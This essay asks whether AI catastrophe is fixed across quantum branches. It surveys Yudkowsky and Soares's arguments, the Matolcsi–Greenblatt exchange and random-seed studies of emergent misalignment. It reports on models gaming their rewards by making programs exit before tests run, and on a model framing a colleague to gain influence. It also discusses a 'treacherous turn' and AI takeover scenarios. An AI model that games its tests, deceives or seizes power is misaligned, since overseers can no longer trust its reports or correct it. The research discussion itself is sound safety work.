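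Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. In the online supplement to their book, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they give the example of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. Similarly, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, but the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal. They add that we know the rules of chess completely, and that our ignorance is about what follows from them, which is called logical uncertainty.

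Yudkowsky made a similar point earlier in *Belief in Intelligence*. When a friend drives him to the airport, he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the route. Small differences in traffic may send the friend down different streets in different branches, but both people reach the airport in almost every branch. He contrasts this with a coin that starts heads up and turns over every minute, where anyone can work out which side will show after a hundred minutes and at any minute along the way.

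This kind of prediction establishes only that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, so the argument also needs a claim about what it would want. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange goals, much as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but left people craving ice cream. Soares doesn't expect the same goals in every branch. In the 2022 discussion he imagined some AIs making paperclips and others making giant gold obelisks, each in a small share of branches. On his view, the doomed branches may look very different, but humanity has lost in all of them.

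According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares think the one easy call we can make about the future is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. But the call is only easy if the AI has a big advantage. Stockfish beats a club player in practically every branch because it is so much stronger. If it started with only a king and two pawns, it would usually lose, and with a handicap somewhere in between, it would win in some branches and lose in others. Kraus doubts that the AI's advantage would be so large. He points out that intelligence is not the same as power, and that the first superhuman systems might be only moderately superhuman. Companies could secure their models better and use cheaper models to watch for signs of malice, and there could be billions of other capable AI agents by then.

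Yudkowsky also writes, in *disjunctions antipredictions etc*, that some propositions about the future seem forced to him, but that these should be relatively rare because the future is hard to predict. The claim that nearly all branches end in doom would have to be one of these rare propositions.

### The hopeful version

The argument from a shared difficulty works equally well if the difficulty is low. If ordinary training produces safe systems, it does so in every branch where developers use it. They probably use it in nearly all branches, since it is cheap and customers want products that follow instructions. Competition is then much less dangerous, because rivals' systems are safe too. In that case, humanity survives in nearly all branches without anyone having to be especially careful or lucky.

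People have been making parts of this case since chatbots became good at following instructions. After GPT-4's release in 2023, one forum user argued that researchers at Soares's institute should move towards thinking alignment is easier than they had believed, because the model seemed to understand human values quite well. In another exchange, someone responded that good behavior from current models was no surprise. They said critics like the philosopher Nick Bostrom had always expected weak systems to behave well, and even to get better at it, until a "treacherous turn" when a system was strong enough to seize power. The other participant answered that this would be a good rebuttal if present models were only pretending to be benevolent, but that they didn't seem to be following any long-term strategy.

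The 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to claim that ordinary training already produces safe systems. It does not show that the agents had a long-term plan to seize power, so someone could still think the remaining faults are fixable in every branch.

Kraus thinks the question is open, but he gives several reasons for optimism that would apply in most branches. Evolution had no engineers to pause it, test the results and make changes, but AI companies do, and they also have commercial and legal reasons to make their systems useful and safe. They can also use each generation of AI to help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on the earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to work near Mars because it worked on Earth.

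Kraus answers that they don't make clear why they expect such a clean break between the two. Whether there is a clean break seems to be mostly the same across branches. Working step by step could therefore fail in nearly every branch that relies on it if there is a break, and succeed in nearly every one if there isn't.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil come close to the hopeful version. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In their 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written", they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and argue that it will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. As evidence, they point out that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone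 patents on the same day. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both developed intensive farming and bureaucratic states despite 10,000 years of separation.

The three also wrote "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If the course of technology is fixed and the case for doom is weak, most branches should reach advanced AI and survive it. Barnett and his colleagues don't need quantum mechanics to say this, and their evidence comes from human history.

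That evidence is about which inventions people make, so it doesn't tell us whether an invention turns out well. *water above the ocean* also accepts technological determinism, and says this is why AI is worrying. If governments no longer depend on their citizens' labour, citizens will have to rely on the kindness of their rulers. This is a bad ending reached from a similar premise, though it isn't doom in the sense used here.

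Drago rejects this premise in *Technocalvinism*, arguing against Mechanize that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, so historical examples may not settle the matter. A person's view of whether competition would lead different branches to the same result may depend as much on her reading of history as on what she knows about AI.

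### Hope that comes from ignorance

The forum user who illustrated shared outcomes with a faulty computer program was tempted to say that AI research probably kills everyone in every branch that descends from the present, but still gave humanity at least a 1 percent chance of survival. The user explained that this hope came mostly from the limits of human prediction. The world's situation looked dire, but it was complicated enough that anyone could be overlooking something important.

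This hope would be the same if the world didn't branch. The user thought that if nearly all branches were doomed, the exceptions weren't worth putting hope in, because it was more likely that the people discussing them were wrong about quantum physics. The user's opponent, who insisted that some branches must contain survivors, agreed that uncertainty about our models of the world matters more here than quantum uncertainty.

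Hope based on ignorance differs from hope in lucky branches because learning more about alignment can destroy the first kind or turn it into confidence. If researchers showed that every available method fails, the 1 percent chance of survival would shrink to almost nothing, leaving only the lucky branches. If they showed that ordinary training works, the chance might rise to 90 percent.

This view also makes very confident forecasts harder to defend. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. If humanity's fate is overdetermined, the other 0.5 percent is mostly Yudkowsky's credence that he has misjudged the situation, which seems low for a forecast about a technology nobody has built yet. Kraus calls such confidence premature, though he adds that uncertainty is also a reason to doubt optimistic forecasts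 and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. An optimist who is sure that humanity survives in nearly all branches should also allow for having overlooked something.

### When a shared difficulty gives a shared ending

Even if alignment is equally hard in every branch, all branches end the same way only if the amount of work people do on it doesn't vary too much. Suppose that humanity survives in a branch if people there do a certain amount of alignment work before anyone builds a system that could take over. In some branches, people do more than in the median branch, perhaps because a war delays chip production or a government funds more research, and in others they do less. Suppose that in about two thirds of branches, by weight, the work done is within a factor of two of the median.

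Assuming a bell curve for how much alignment work people do across branches, humanity survives in fewer than one branch in ten billion, by weight, if alignment takes a hundred times as much work as people do in the median branch. It survives in nearly all branches if alignment takes a hundredth as much, and in about 31 percent if it takes 1.4 times as much. Nearly all branches therefore end the same way only if the work required is far more or far less than people typically manage.

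A forecaster who doesn't know the difficulty therefore has to ask how likely it is to be close. Suppose she gives humanity a 50 percent chance because her median estimate of the work required equals the work done in the median branch. If her uncertainty also follows a bell curve, and both curves are on a scale of doublings, the cross-branch correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\right)$$

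where $s$ is the spread of her uncertainty divided by the spread between branches. The table shows what this means if the spread between branches stays at a factor of two.

| Two thirds of her credence about the difficulty is within a factor of | $s$ | Cross-branch correlation | Credence that $F$ is between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 1/3 | 0.06 | over 99% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.71 | 33% |
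| about 1,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 10% |

The first row is close to Anna's opinion, the second is exactly Bashir's, and the last is close to Carol's. Researchers can't agree whether alignment is nearly solved or unsolvable, so being uncertain by a factor of eight or even a thousand doesn't seem excessive, which favours Soares. But the factor of two between branches is made up. If it were eight, someone uncertain by a factor of a thousand would have a correlation of about 0.74, not 0.91. Luck in training also lowers the correlation if the same amount of work can succeed in one branch and fail in another.

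Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that practically all of the difficulty is in making AI less than certain to kill everyone. He thinks a team that managed this could probably get the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. If he is right, only a narrow range of effort would give a branch roughly even odds of survival, so branches with such odds are less likely.

People may also do more work when the problem is harder, which would make middling outcomes more likely. If alignment is hard, systems may fail visibly before they are dangerous enough to kill everyone, and people may respond by working harder or slowing AI development. If it looks easy, they may cut corners. Kraus thinks public alarm could lead governments to act, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humanity responds well to shocks. If each doubling of difficulty led people in every branch to do about 1.4 times as much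 work, which is half a doubling, the forecaster in the third row would have a correlation of 0.49, and her credence that $F$ is between 0.1 and 0.9 would rise from 33 to 61 percent.

Policy could divide the branches even if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Their book claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, so they propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. If governments agree to such a treaty in a third of branches by weight and it holds permanently, humanity survives in at least a third of branches by weight. Nearly all branches would end the same way only if governments refused in nearly all of them or agreed in nearly all of them, and alignment being equally hard in every branch doesn't imply either.

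## The view that branches end differently

However hard alignment is, humanity can survive in some branches and not in others if governments sign a lasting treaty in only some of them. The claim that branches end differently has a weak and a strong form. The weak claim is that humanity almost certainly survives in some branches, though they may carry hardly any weight. The strong claim is that these branches carry a substantial share of the weight, say a tenth or more, even if alignment is hard.

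### Some survivors or many

The weak claim is easy to accept because a single surviving branch makes it true, and the LessWrong user with the cosmic-ray example was certain of it. But the user didn't say how much weight the surviving branches have. Survival might vary between branches as the weather does, or it might require an extremely unlikely coincidence like the failed calculation, which the user estimated would happen about once in $10^{2370}$ years of all the world's computing. The strong claim is true only if survival varies more like the weather.

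The user, who thought model uncertainty mattered more than quantum uncertainty, also conceded that the branches in which humanity survives, though they almost certainly exist, needn't account for most of anyone's hope. A forecaster might give humanity a 30 percent chance almost entirely because alignment could turn out to be easy, while being sure that, if it is hard, the surviving branches hold $10^{-30}$ of the weight. She accepts the weak claim that some branches almost certainly survive, but rejects the strong claim that they account for most of her hope. General arguments about lucky accidents don't show that she is wrong.

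### How chance could change the ending

Small events can have large effects in living things, as they do in a lottery machine. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion pointed out that molecules in a cell move at random, with strong quantum effects on their motion, and that the resulting noise can delay a nerve signal or affect whether a nerve cell fires. The participant guessed that other people could notice the difference within weeks and that important decisions would differ within years, though the timescale was uncertain. Molecular noise also affects where chromosomes swap pieces as eggs and sperm form, so branches that split before a child is conceived can end up with different children.

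Soares accepts that quantum events change who is born. This could matter a great deal for AI, since a small number of people founded the leading companies and the field of alignment research. But a child conceived after the branching date needs at least twenty years to become a researcher or a minister, so different births can hardly affect the outcome if the danger is five years away.

Illness and accidents make branches diverge faster. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposed a way for survivors in some branches to bargain with hostile AIs in others, which led to a long argument with Soares about how much branches differ. Matolcsi thought it hard to put the yearly chance that a researcher of Soares's importance dies, falls seriously ill or loses a career to scandal below 0.1 percent. Even in a year without such events, somebody loses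 a few weeks to illness in one branch but not in another.

Political events can have larger effects. In one of Matolcsi's examples, a nuclear attack on Taiwan halts progress in chips, and a president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalises the experiments, which then work. The story is far-fetched, but it shows how one event can make another useful. Genetically enhanced children would normally grow up too late to help with alignment, and the halt gives them time. More ordinary events, such as a close election or a minister changing her mind about a treaty, could have a similar effect.

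Such events may not often change the ending. Soares says people don't yet know how open the public is to argument, or how sensibly governments will respond when opinion shifts. These may be much the same in every branch that splits from today, even if the ministers and the speeches differ. Someone else in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion thought it would be fairly weird for quantum fluctuations to grow large enough to avert a catastrophe, particularly if the catastrophe is a basin of attraction, meaning an outcome that many different starting points lead to.

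### The value of one researcher's work

Matolcsi and Soares were arguing about a particular number. In 2022, Soares had imagined that humanity was 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. Each coincidence halves the weight, so the branches where all of them go well have a weight of $2^{-75}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-23}$. (He chose 75 because survivors with less weight than that couldn't afford to buy even one star from the AI in a doomed branch.)

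If eleven independent events, each with a weight of one in a hundred, would together save humanity, the branches where all eleven happen would carry $10^{-22}$ of the weight, which is more than $2^{-75}$. If several such runs of luck would each be enough, the branches where humanity survives would carry at least as much weight as the most likely run. Matolcsi found it very surprising that the outcome could be so firmly fixed over five years, because the world felt more chaotic to him than that.

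Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to quantify this feeling. He guessed that Soares was 35, and supposed that the probability of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never existed. He thought a much smaller contribution would be surprising and might mean that Soares should be doing something else. A chance event 35 years earlier could have given Soares's parents a different child, so a single quantum coin toss at the right moment can change the risk by about one in ten billion.

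This sets a floor under the surviving share. Suppose an event happens in branches with total weight $w$, and humanity's surviving share is higher by $v$ in those branches than in the rest. The share in the rest can't be less than 0, so it must be at least $v$ where the event happens, and over all the branches

$$F \ge wv$$

If Soares exists in half of the weight and his existence is worth $10^{-10}$, then $F$ is at least $5 \times 10^{-11}$, about two trillion times $2^{-75}$.

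This calculation counts branches from before Soares's birth, so Greenblatt offered another that goes back only ten years. Perhaps ten quantum coins could affect the weather or which children are born, and so whether Soares catches an illness that costs him a week. A week is about a thousandth of his work over a twenty-year career, so it is worth about one in ten trillion. Branches where all ten coins land the right way have a weight of about a thousandth, so $F$ is at least about $10^{-16}$, more than three million times $2^{-75}$. Greenblatt was sure the coins could be used more efficiently, although he was very unsure in general how much a single coin changes.

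Matolcsi made a similar argument in reverse, starting from a share below $2^{-75}$ and working out what Soares's time would be worth. He estimated that a year from now, a branch at the 90th percentile of luck will contain about a hundredth of a year more of Soares's work than the median branch. If humanity survives in less than $2^{-75}$ of all branches by weight, its share of survival among the luckiest tenth can be at most ten times that, or about $2^{-72}$. A hundredth of a year of Soares's work is then worth less than $2^{-72}$, and a full year less than about $2^{-65}$. (Matolcsi gave the looser limit of $2^{-62}$.) He allowed that the work might still be worth doing because the stakes are so large, but thought that if the share were more like $2^{-100}$, Soares should work on malaria instead.

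Even if these arguments succeed, they don't support the strong claim. A share of one in ten billion is far larger than $2^{-75}$, but it is hardly better for anyone hoping that survivors are common. Greenblatt said it would be a rough position to bargain from.

### What the calculation averages over

Greenblatt pointed out a weakness in his own argument. He had averaged over logical facts, some of which presumably make Soares's work very helpful and others nearly useless, when he needed the effect across all the quantum branches. He wasn't sure how to fix this but thought the argument was roughly right.

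The weakness seems more serious than that. Suppose Soares has a credence of one in a million that humanity's situation is finely balanced, and that in this case his existence raises the surviving share by one in ten thousand. Suppose he also thinks that in every other case the share is within $10^{-30}$ of 0 or 1, and his existence makes practically no difference. His existence still raises the share by an average of $10^{-6} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-10}$, as Greenblatt supposed. But if alignment is hopeless, the share is at most $10^{-30}$, and the floor of $5 \times 10^{-11}$ is too high by many orders of magnitude.

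Greenblatt's calculation limits the expected share, $E[F]$, but nobody in the argument needed that limit, because someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance already has an expected share of 0.2. Soares was talking about the share in the cases where humanity is doomed. To conclude anything about those cases, Greenblatt would have to show that one more good researcher is worth something like one in ten billion even there.

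Another commenter under Matolcsi's essay wanted to ignore the branch count, at least as a first approximation, and use the probability that people build an aligned AI. The commenter put that probability at 10 percent, give or take a factor of ten. Using it also replaces the share of branches in which humanity survives with an average.

Greenblatt's argument rules out an extreme version of the view that all branches end alike. Suppose someone were certain that the share, counted from before Soares's birth, lies within $2^{-75}$ of 0 or 1. Then a quantum coin could not change the share by more than about $2^{-74}$, so his existence could not raise it by $10^{-10}$ even on average. Anyone who accepts Greenblatt's figure must therefore give some credence to a less extreme share. But a credence of about one in ten billion is enough, so this concedes very little.

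Soares agreed that in some of the cases he finds plausible, the share of branches in which humanity survives, counting from now, is well above $2^{-75}$. He said his choices have a point because of the cases where survival is sensitive to them, which is true whether or not the universe is deterministic. So he can think his work is worthwhile and also think that chance will almost never save Earth if it is as doomed as it looks to him.

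Greenblatt's starting figure is also open to doubt. Another commenter suggested that one person's work might make no difference even though the work of many does, and that people could still have a reason to contribute, as they do to vote. If so, we can infer little from Soares's decision to work on alignment about how much his existence changes the share of branches in which humanity survives.

The bell-curve model of alignment work can give an estimate for the hard case itself, without averaging. If alignment takes a hundred times the median work, and the spread between branches is again a factor of two, the surviving share is about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$. If Soares does a thousandth of the work, he raises the share by about $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$. That is much less than Greenblatt supposed but billions of times more than $2^{-75}$. The share would fall below $2^{-75}$ only if alignment took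 roughly a thousand times the median work. However, the spread between branches is a made-up figure, and it depends on when one starts counting.

### Decades, years and final moments

Much of the disagreement turned out to be about when the branches split. Soares had written about branches that split at the "last minute", which Matolcsi at first took to mean the last sixty seconds, but Soares meant it loosely. He also explained that $2^{-75}$ was the threshold for buying a star, not his estimate of the surviving share, and that he was asking how far back one must go before the share rises above that threshold.

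He thought that if people can already hear self-replicating factories coming towards them, humanity survives in far less than $2^{-75}$ of the branches from that moment. But if humanity is doomed today, he thought 75 quantum coins tossed fifty years ago could very likely have saved it, because that many coins can change the population many times over. His best guess was that saving it with coins tossed today would take more than 75. He said that he hadn't thought about this in detail, that the number probably varied between the doomed cases he considered likely, and that someone might think of a cleverer way to use the coins.

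He expects such small shares near the end because luck would have to replace research. As a very rough rule, he suggested that if people have no idea how to build a safe AI, saving them takes about as many coins as specifying one, given what they already know. Seventy-five coins can specify about nine characters of text, which is very little of a design. But luck could instead give people ten more years, or produce a few people able to find the design themselves, and that might take far fewer coins. The earlier the coins are tossed, the more of these indirect routes there are.

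The table below uses the model of alignment work to show how much the date might matter. It assumes that alignment takes eight times as much work as people do in the median branch. The spreads are invented, but earlier dates should have larger spreads because the branches have had longer to diverge.

| Counting from | Two thirds of branches do an amount of work within a factor of | Surviving share |
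|---|---|---|
| a few months before the danger | 1.2 | $2 \times 10^{-30}$ |
| a year or two before | 1.5 | 1 in 7 million |
| a decade before | 2 | 1 in 740 |
| several decades before | 4 | 7% |
| a century or more before | 8 | 16% |

Alignment is equally hard in every row of the table, but the share of branches in which humanity survives grows as the date gets earlier. If alignment instead took an eighth of the median work, the table would show the share of doomed branches, and an earlier date would make doom more common.

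The smallest share in the table is probably much too small, since a bell curve gives hardly any weight to sudden shocks. Suppose that, even over a few months, a war that destroys the world's chip factories has a weight of one in a million, and that it gives people enough time to do the necessary work. Then the surviving share is at least one in a million, not $2 \times 10^{-30}$. This is a version of Matolcsi's point about Taiwan, and it seems to me the better reason to doubt that today's share is below $2^{-75}$.

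Soares also gave an example in which the difference between branches comes entirely from the distant past. One branch in a billion looks like dath ilan, a much better organised Earth from Yudkowsky's fiction, and the rest look like ours. Humanity survives in nearly all of the dath ilan branches and almost none of the others. Counted from before the histories diverged, the share of branches in which humanity survives is one in a billion, about the chance that thirty quantum coins all land heads. Counted from today in a branch like ours, it is close to zero. Matolcsi asked why one should count from now and not from 200 years ago. An early date may be right for his bargain, but not for a forecast made today.

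Some of Soares's smallest figures are for a narrower share than $F$. He was often discussing only branches where the same people survive, because he doubted that survivors would pay much to rescue strangers. People can be strict about who counts as the same person. Soares once saw a friend lose a treat on a quantum coin toss and mourn that somebody else, the friend's counterpart in the other branch, would get to eat it. $F$ includes any branch where humanity survives, whoever is alive there, so it can be much larger.

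The share drops most at what Soares calls points of no return, after which chance can no longer plausibly save a doomed branch. He didn't know whether these points come weeks, months or years before the end, but he ruled out decades, since a different population could grow up in that time. A branch might pass one without anyone noticing. For example, a government might let talks lapse, or a company might give an AI system access to its own training code, and the share in that branch might fall from one in ten to one in a trillion. Branches would reach these points at different times, and some would never reach one.

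Branches could also end differently if alignment is easy. RussellThor, another commenter under Matolcsi's essay, supposed that humanity might have a chance of only $10^{-20}$ if alignment is almost impossible, but about 95 percent rather than 99.9999 percent if it is easy, because people might still destroy themselves with AI that falls short of superintelligence. He thought the actual odds were closer to even and the outcome was not so overdetermined. If he is right about the easy case, about one branch in twenty is doomed, depending on whether people misuse systems that do what they are told. Wars, accidents and the decisions of a few leaders could easily differ between branches.

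## Evidence on how far the outcome is fixed in advance

Soares and his critics mostly guessed how much branches differ. Researchers can get some evidence by training the same AI system several times and checking whether it turns out the same. The bell-curve model of alignment work is only an illustration, but it shows what such experiments would have to measure.

Take again the forecaster whose bell curves for the shared difficulty and for the effort across branches have the same centre, so that she gives humanity a 50 percent chance. Choose units so that her uncertainty about the difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, which means that about two thirds of her credence lies within 1 of the centre. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of effort between branches, which is the earlier ratio $s$ turned upside down. If the difficulty is $D$ above the centre, the surviving share is

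$$F = \Phi(-D/r)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its centre.

If $r$ is 0.1, the surviving share is between 1 and 99 percent only when the difficulty is within 0.23 of the centre, and the forecaster gives that an 18 percent chance. If $r$ is 1, $-D/r$ follows the standard normal distribution, which $\Phi$ describes, so the surviving share is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, as in Bashir. In the table, variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the total variance is the variance from the forecaster's uncertainty plus the variance between branches.

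| $r$ | Part of the total variance that lies between branches | Credence that $F$ is between 1 and 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 51% |
| 1 | 50% | 98% |

All of these forecasters give humanity a 50 percent chance of survival. Soares's guess that the outcome is grossly overdetermined fits the first two rows, where differences between branches account for at most a hundredth of the total variance. If they account for a twelfth, the share of branches in which humanity survives is about as likely as not to be somewhere in the middle. The dispute is therefore about $r$, which can be small because branches hardly differ or because people know very little about the difficulty.

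Some evidence suggests that people know very little about the facts shared by all branches. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to suggest violence as a way to make quick money and to advocate wiping out humanity. This is called emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a particular task) leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated topics. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict it. How networks generalise from insecure code is the same in every branch, so the experts were surprised because they didn't know a shared fact.

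### Running the same training again

The closest a laboratory can come to comparing quantum branches is to repeat a training run and change only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The seed determines, for example, the order in which a network receives its training examples. The task is equally hard in both runs, so any difference between the results is luck.

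The best-known experiment of this kind is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, the 100 copies got between 83.6 and 84.8 percent right. On questions that required recognising, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", they got between 0 and 66.2 percent right.

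*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups of copies within this spread, one that used the grammar of the sentences and another that went roughly by which words they contained. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the network's error, and the two groups had ended up in separate valleys. Their answers to the ordinary questions did not show which group a copy belonged to. If alignment worked like this, luck would determine whether branches that used the same method got safe or unsafe systems.

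It isn't clear whether luck matters less in larger models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT, both tiny compared with current systems, 1,000 times each. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. But Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. The two results are compatible, since the first is about fine-tuning on one small task and the second is about how similarly models predict text. Alignment depends on both fine-tuning and training to predict text, so neither result settles the question.

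Luck also affects safety, though perhaps less dramatically. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of instructions, using five random seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though part of that gap came from randomness in how the models answer.

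### Recipes and seeds compared

Few researchers repeat their runs, because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with two seeds each. They also trained copies on secure code, had every copy complete 240 sentences several times, and used an AI judge to score the completions from 0 to 10. When given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while one trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

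The difference between the average scores of the secure and insecure copies measures emergent misalignment. It was statistically significant for both seeds in only two of the 12 models, and for one seed in another three. The table gives the difference for these five.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 |
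| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 |

These numbers allow a rough comparison of recipes and seeds. A recipe is everything a developer chooses, here mainly the starting model. The gaps between the two columns imply a variance of about 0.44 between seeds. The five models' averages have a variance of about 1.40. An average of two runs contains half of the variance between seeds, so subtracting 0.22 leaves about 1.18 between recipes. About 73 percent of the variation therefore comes from recipes and 27 percent from seeds. If the seven models missing from the table had scored exactly zero both times, the share from seeds would be about 13 percent.

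Suppose a forecaster knew that developers would use one of these five models but not which, and that branches differed only in the seed. In the threshold model, $r$ would then be about 0.6, and she would be about 84 percent confident that humanity survives in between 1 and 99 percent of branches. With the lower figure of 13 percent, she would still be about 63 percent confident. So even when recipes matter much more than seeds, differences in seed can leave both survival and doom common across branches.

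The calculation is fragile. With 720 completions per copy, some of the difference between seeds is measurement noise, which makes luck look more important than it is. The second seed gave the higher number for all five models, and five independent pairs would all differ in the same direction only one time in sixteen. If the seed set the order of the examples for every model, one order may have been worse for all of them, but this is speculation.

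Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training, when the models had already learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the coding skill. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who checked the model regularly could have stopped in time with either seed, so how carefully developers check could matter more than which seed they use.

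Whether the recipe or the seed matters more also depends on what is measured. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the seed explained 85.3 percent of the variation in one measure of fairness between ethnic groups, and the amount of compression explained 8.3 percent. For fairness by gender and by age, compression explained 87.5 and 90.8 percent. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe, but all three seeds produced a model that always reasoned in Greek. Nobody knows whether the trait that matters for survival varies between seeds, as accuracy did, or stays the same, as reasoning in Greek did.

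### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models became misaligned in other ways after learning to do this on coding tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result with four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). In one version, they trained the models on invented documents that described the hacks, then ran the coding stage with two random seeds per model.

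Across eight runs, with two seeds for each of four models, both Olmo models learned to hack every time and the GPT-OSS models never did. In this small sample, whether a model learned to hack depended on the model and not on the seed. The seed had more effect on how misaligned the Olmo models became. The smaller one had an overall misalignment rate of 12.8 percent with one seed and 10.0 percent with the other, and the larger one 6.3 and 5.7 percent. The difference was wider in a test where an AI could frame a colleague to gain influence, which the smaller model did 65 percent of the time with one seed and 39 percent with the other.

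Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, have the clearest comparison, because they repeated each condition four or five times and counted each whole run as one data point. They tested whether documents that present reward hacking as acceptable would stop a model from becoming misaligned when it learned to hack. Saying so in the prompt during training does work, but the documents made misalignment worse. Models that had hacked without reading them scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment, and models that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The ranges don't overlap, and a complete separation in either direction would happen by chance about one time in a hundred.

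In the threshold model, if a score of 0.365 separated safe systems from dangerous ones, the recipe would determine whether each run was safe, and the seed would make no difference. If the threshold were 0.45, all the runs without the documents would be safe, and the seed would determine which of the others were. The same variation between seeds can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the threshold, and nobody knows the threshold for a system that could take over.

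Learning to cheat in training doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, a project that Ryan Greenblatt mentored, Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of hackable coding tasks without first telling them about the hacks. The models learned to cheat often but showed almost no broader misalignment, even when the training prompts called cheating evil. Both models became broadly misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, so they weren't immune to it.

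A commenter on their post claimed that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment by teaching models to hack had failed and went unpublished for that reason. If so, the published experiments overstate how often this kind of training produces misalignment. The missing failures may distort the measured variation between seeds less, but most repeated runs use training methods that researchers already knew would have some effect.

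### Different routes to the same result

Some experiments suggest that many kinds of training can lead to the same misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to be harmful on only one topic, but that general harmfulness is a more stable and efficient solution. Models fine-tuned on different data also came to represent general misalignment internally in the same way.

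Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether training could reach a different solution. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets how large a step the network takes at each point in training. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the advice equally well. They tested only one model and one set of advice, and a more radical change to the method might have produced such a model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on harmful data about medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time.

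These results make it more plausible that branches end alike if their developers use similar methods, despite small differences. But results vary much more when the methods and models differ more. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible), the average effect ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen's low figure may reflect its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method left much of the network unchanged. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may have raised its score.

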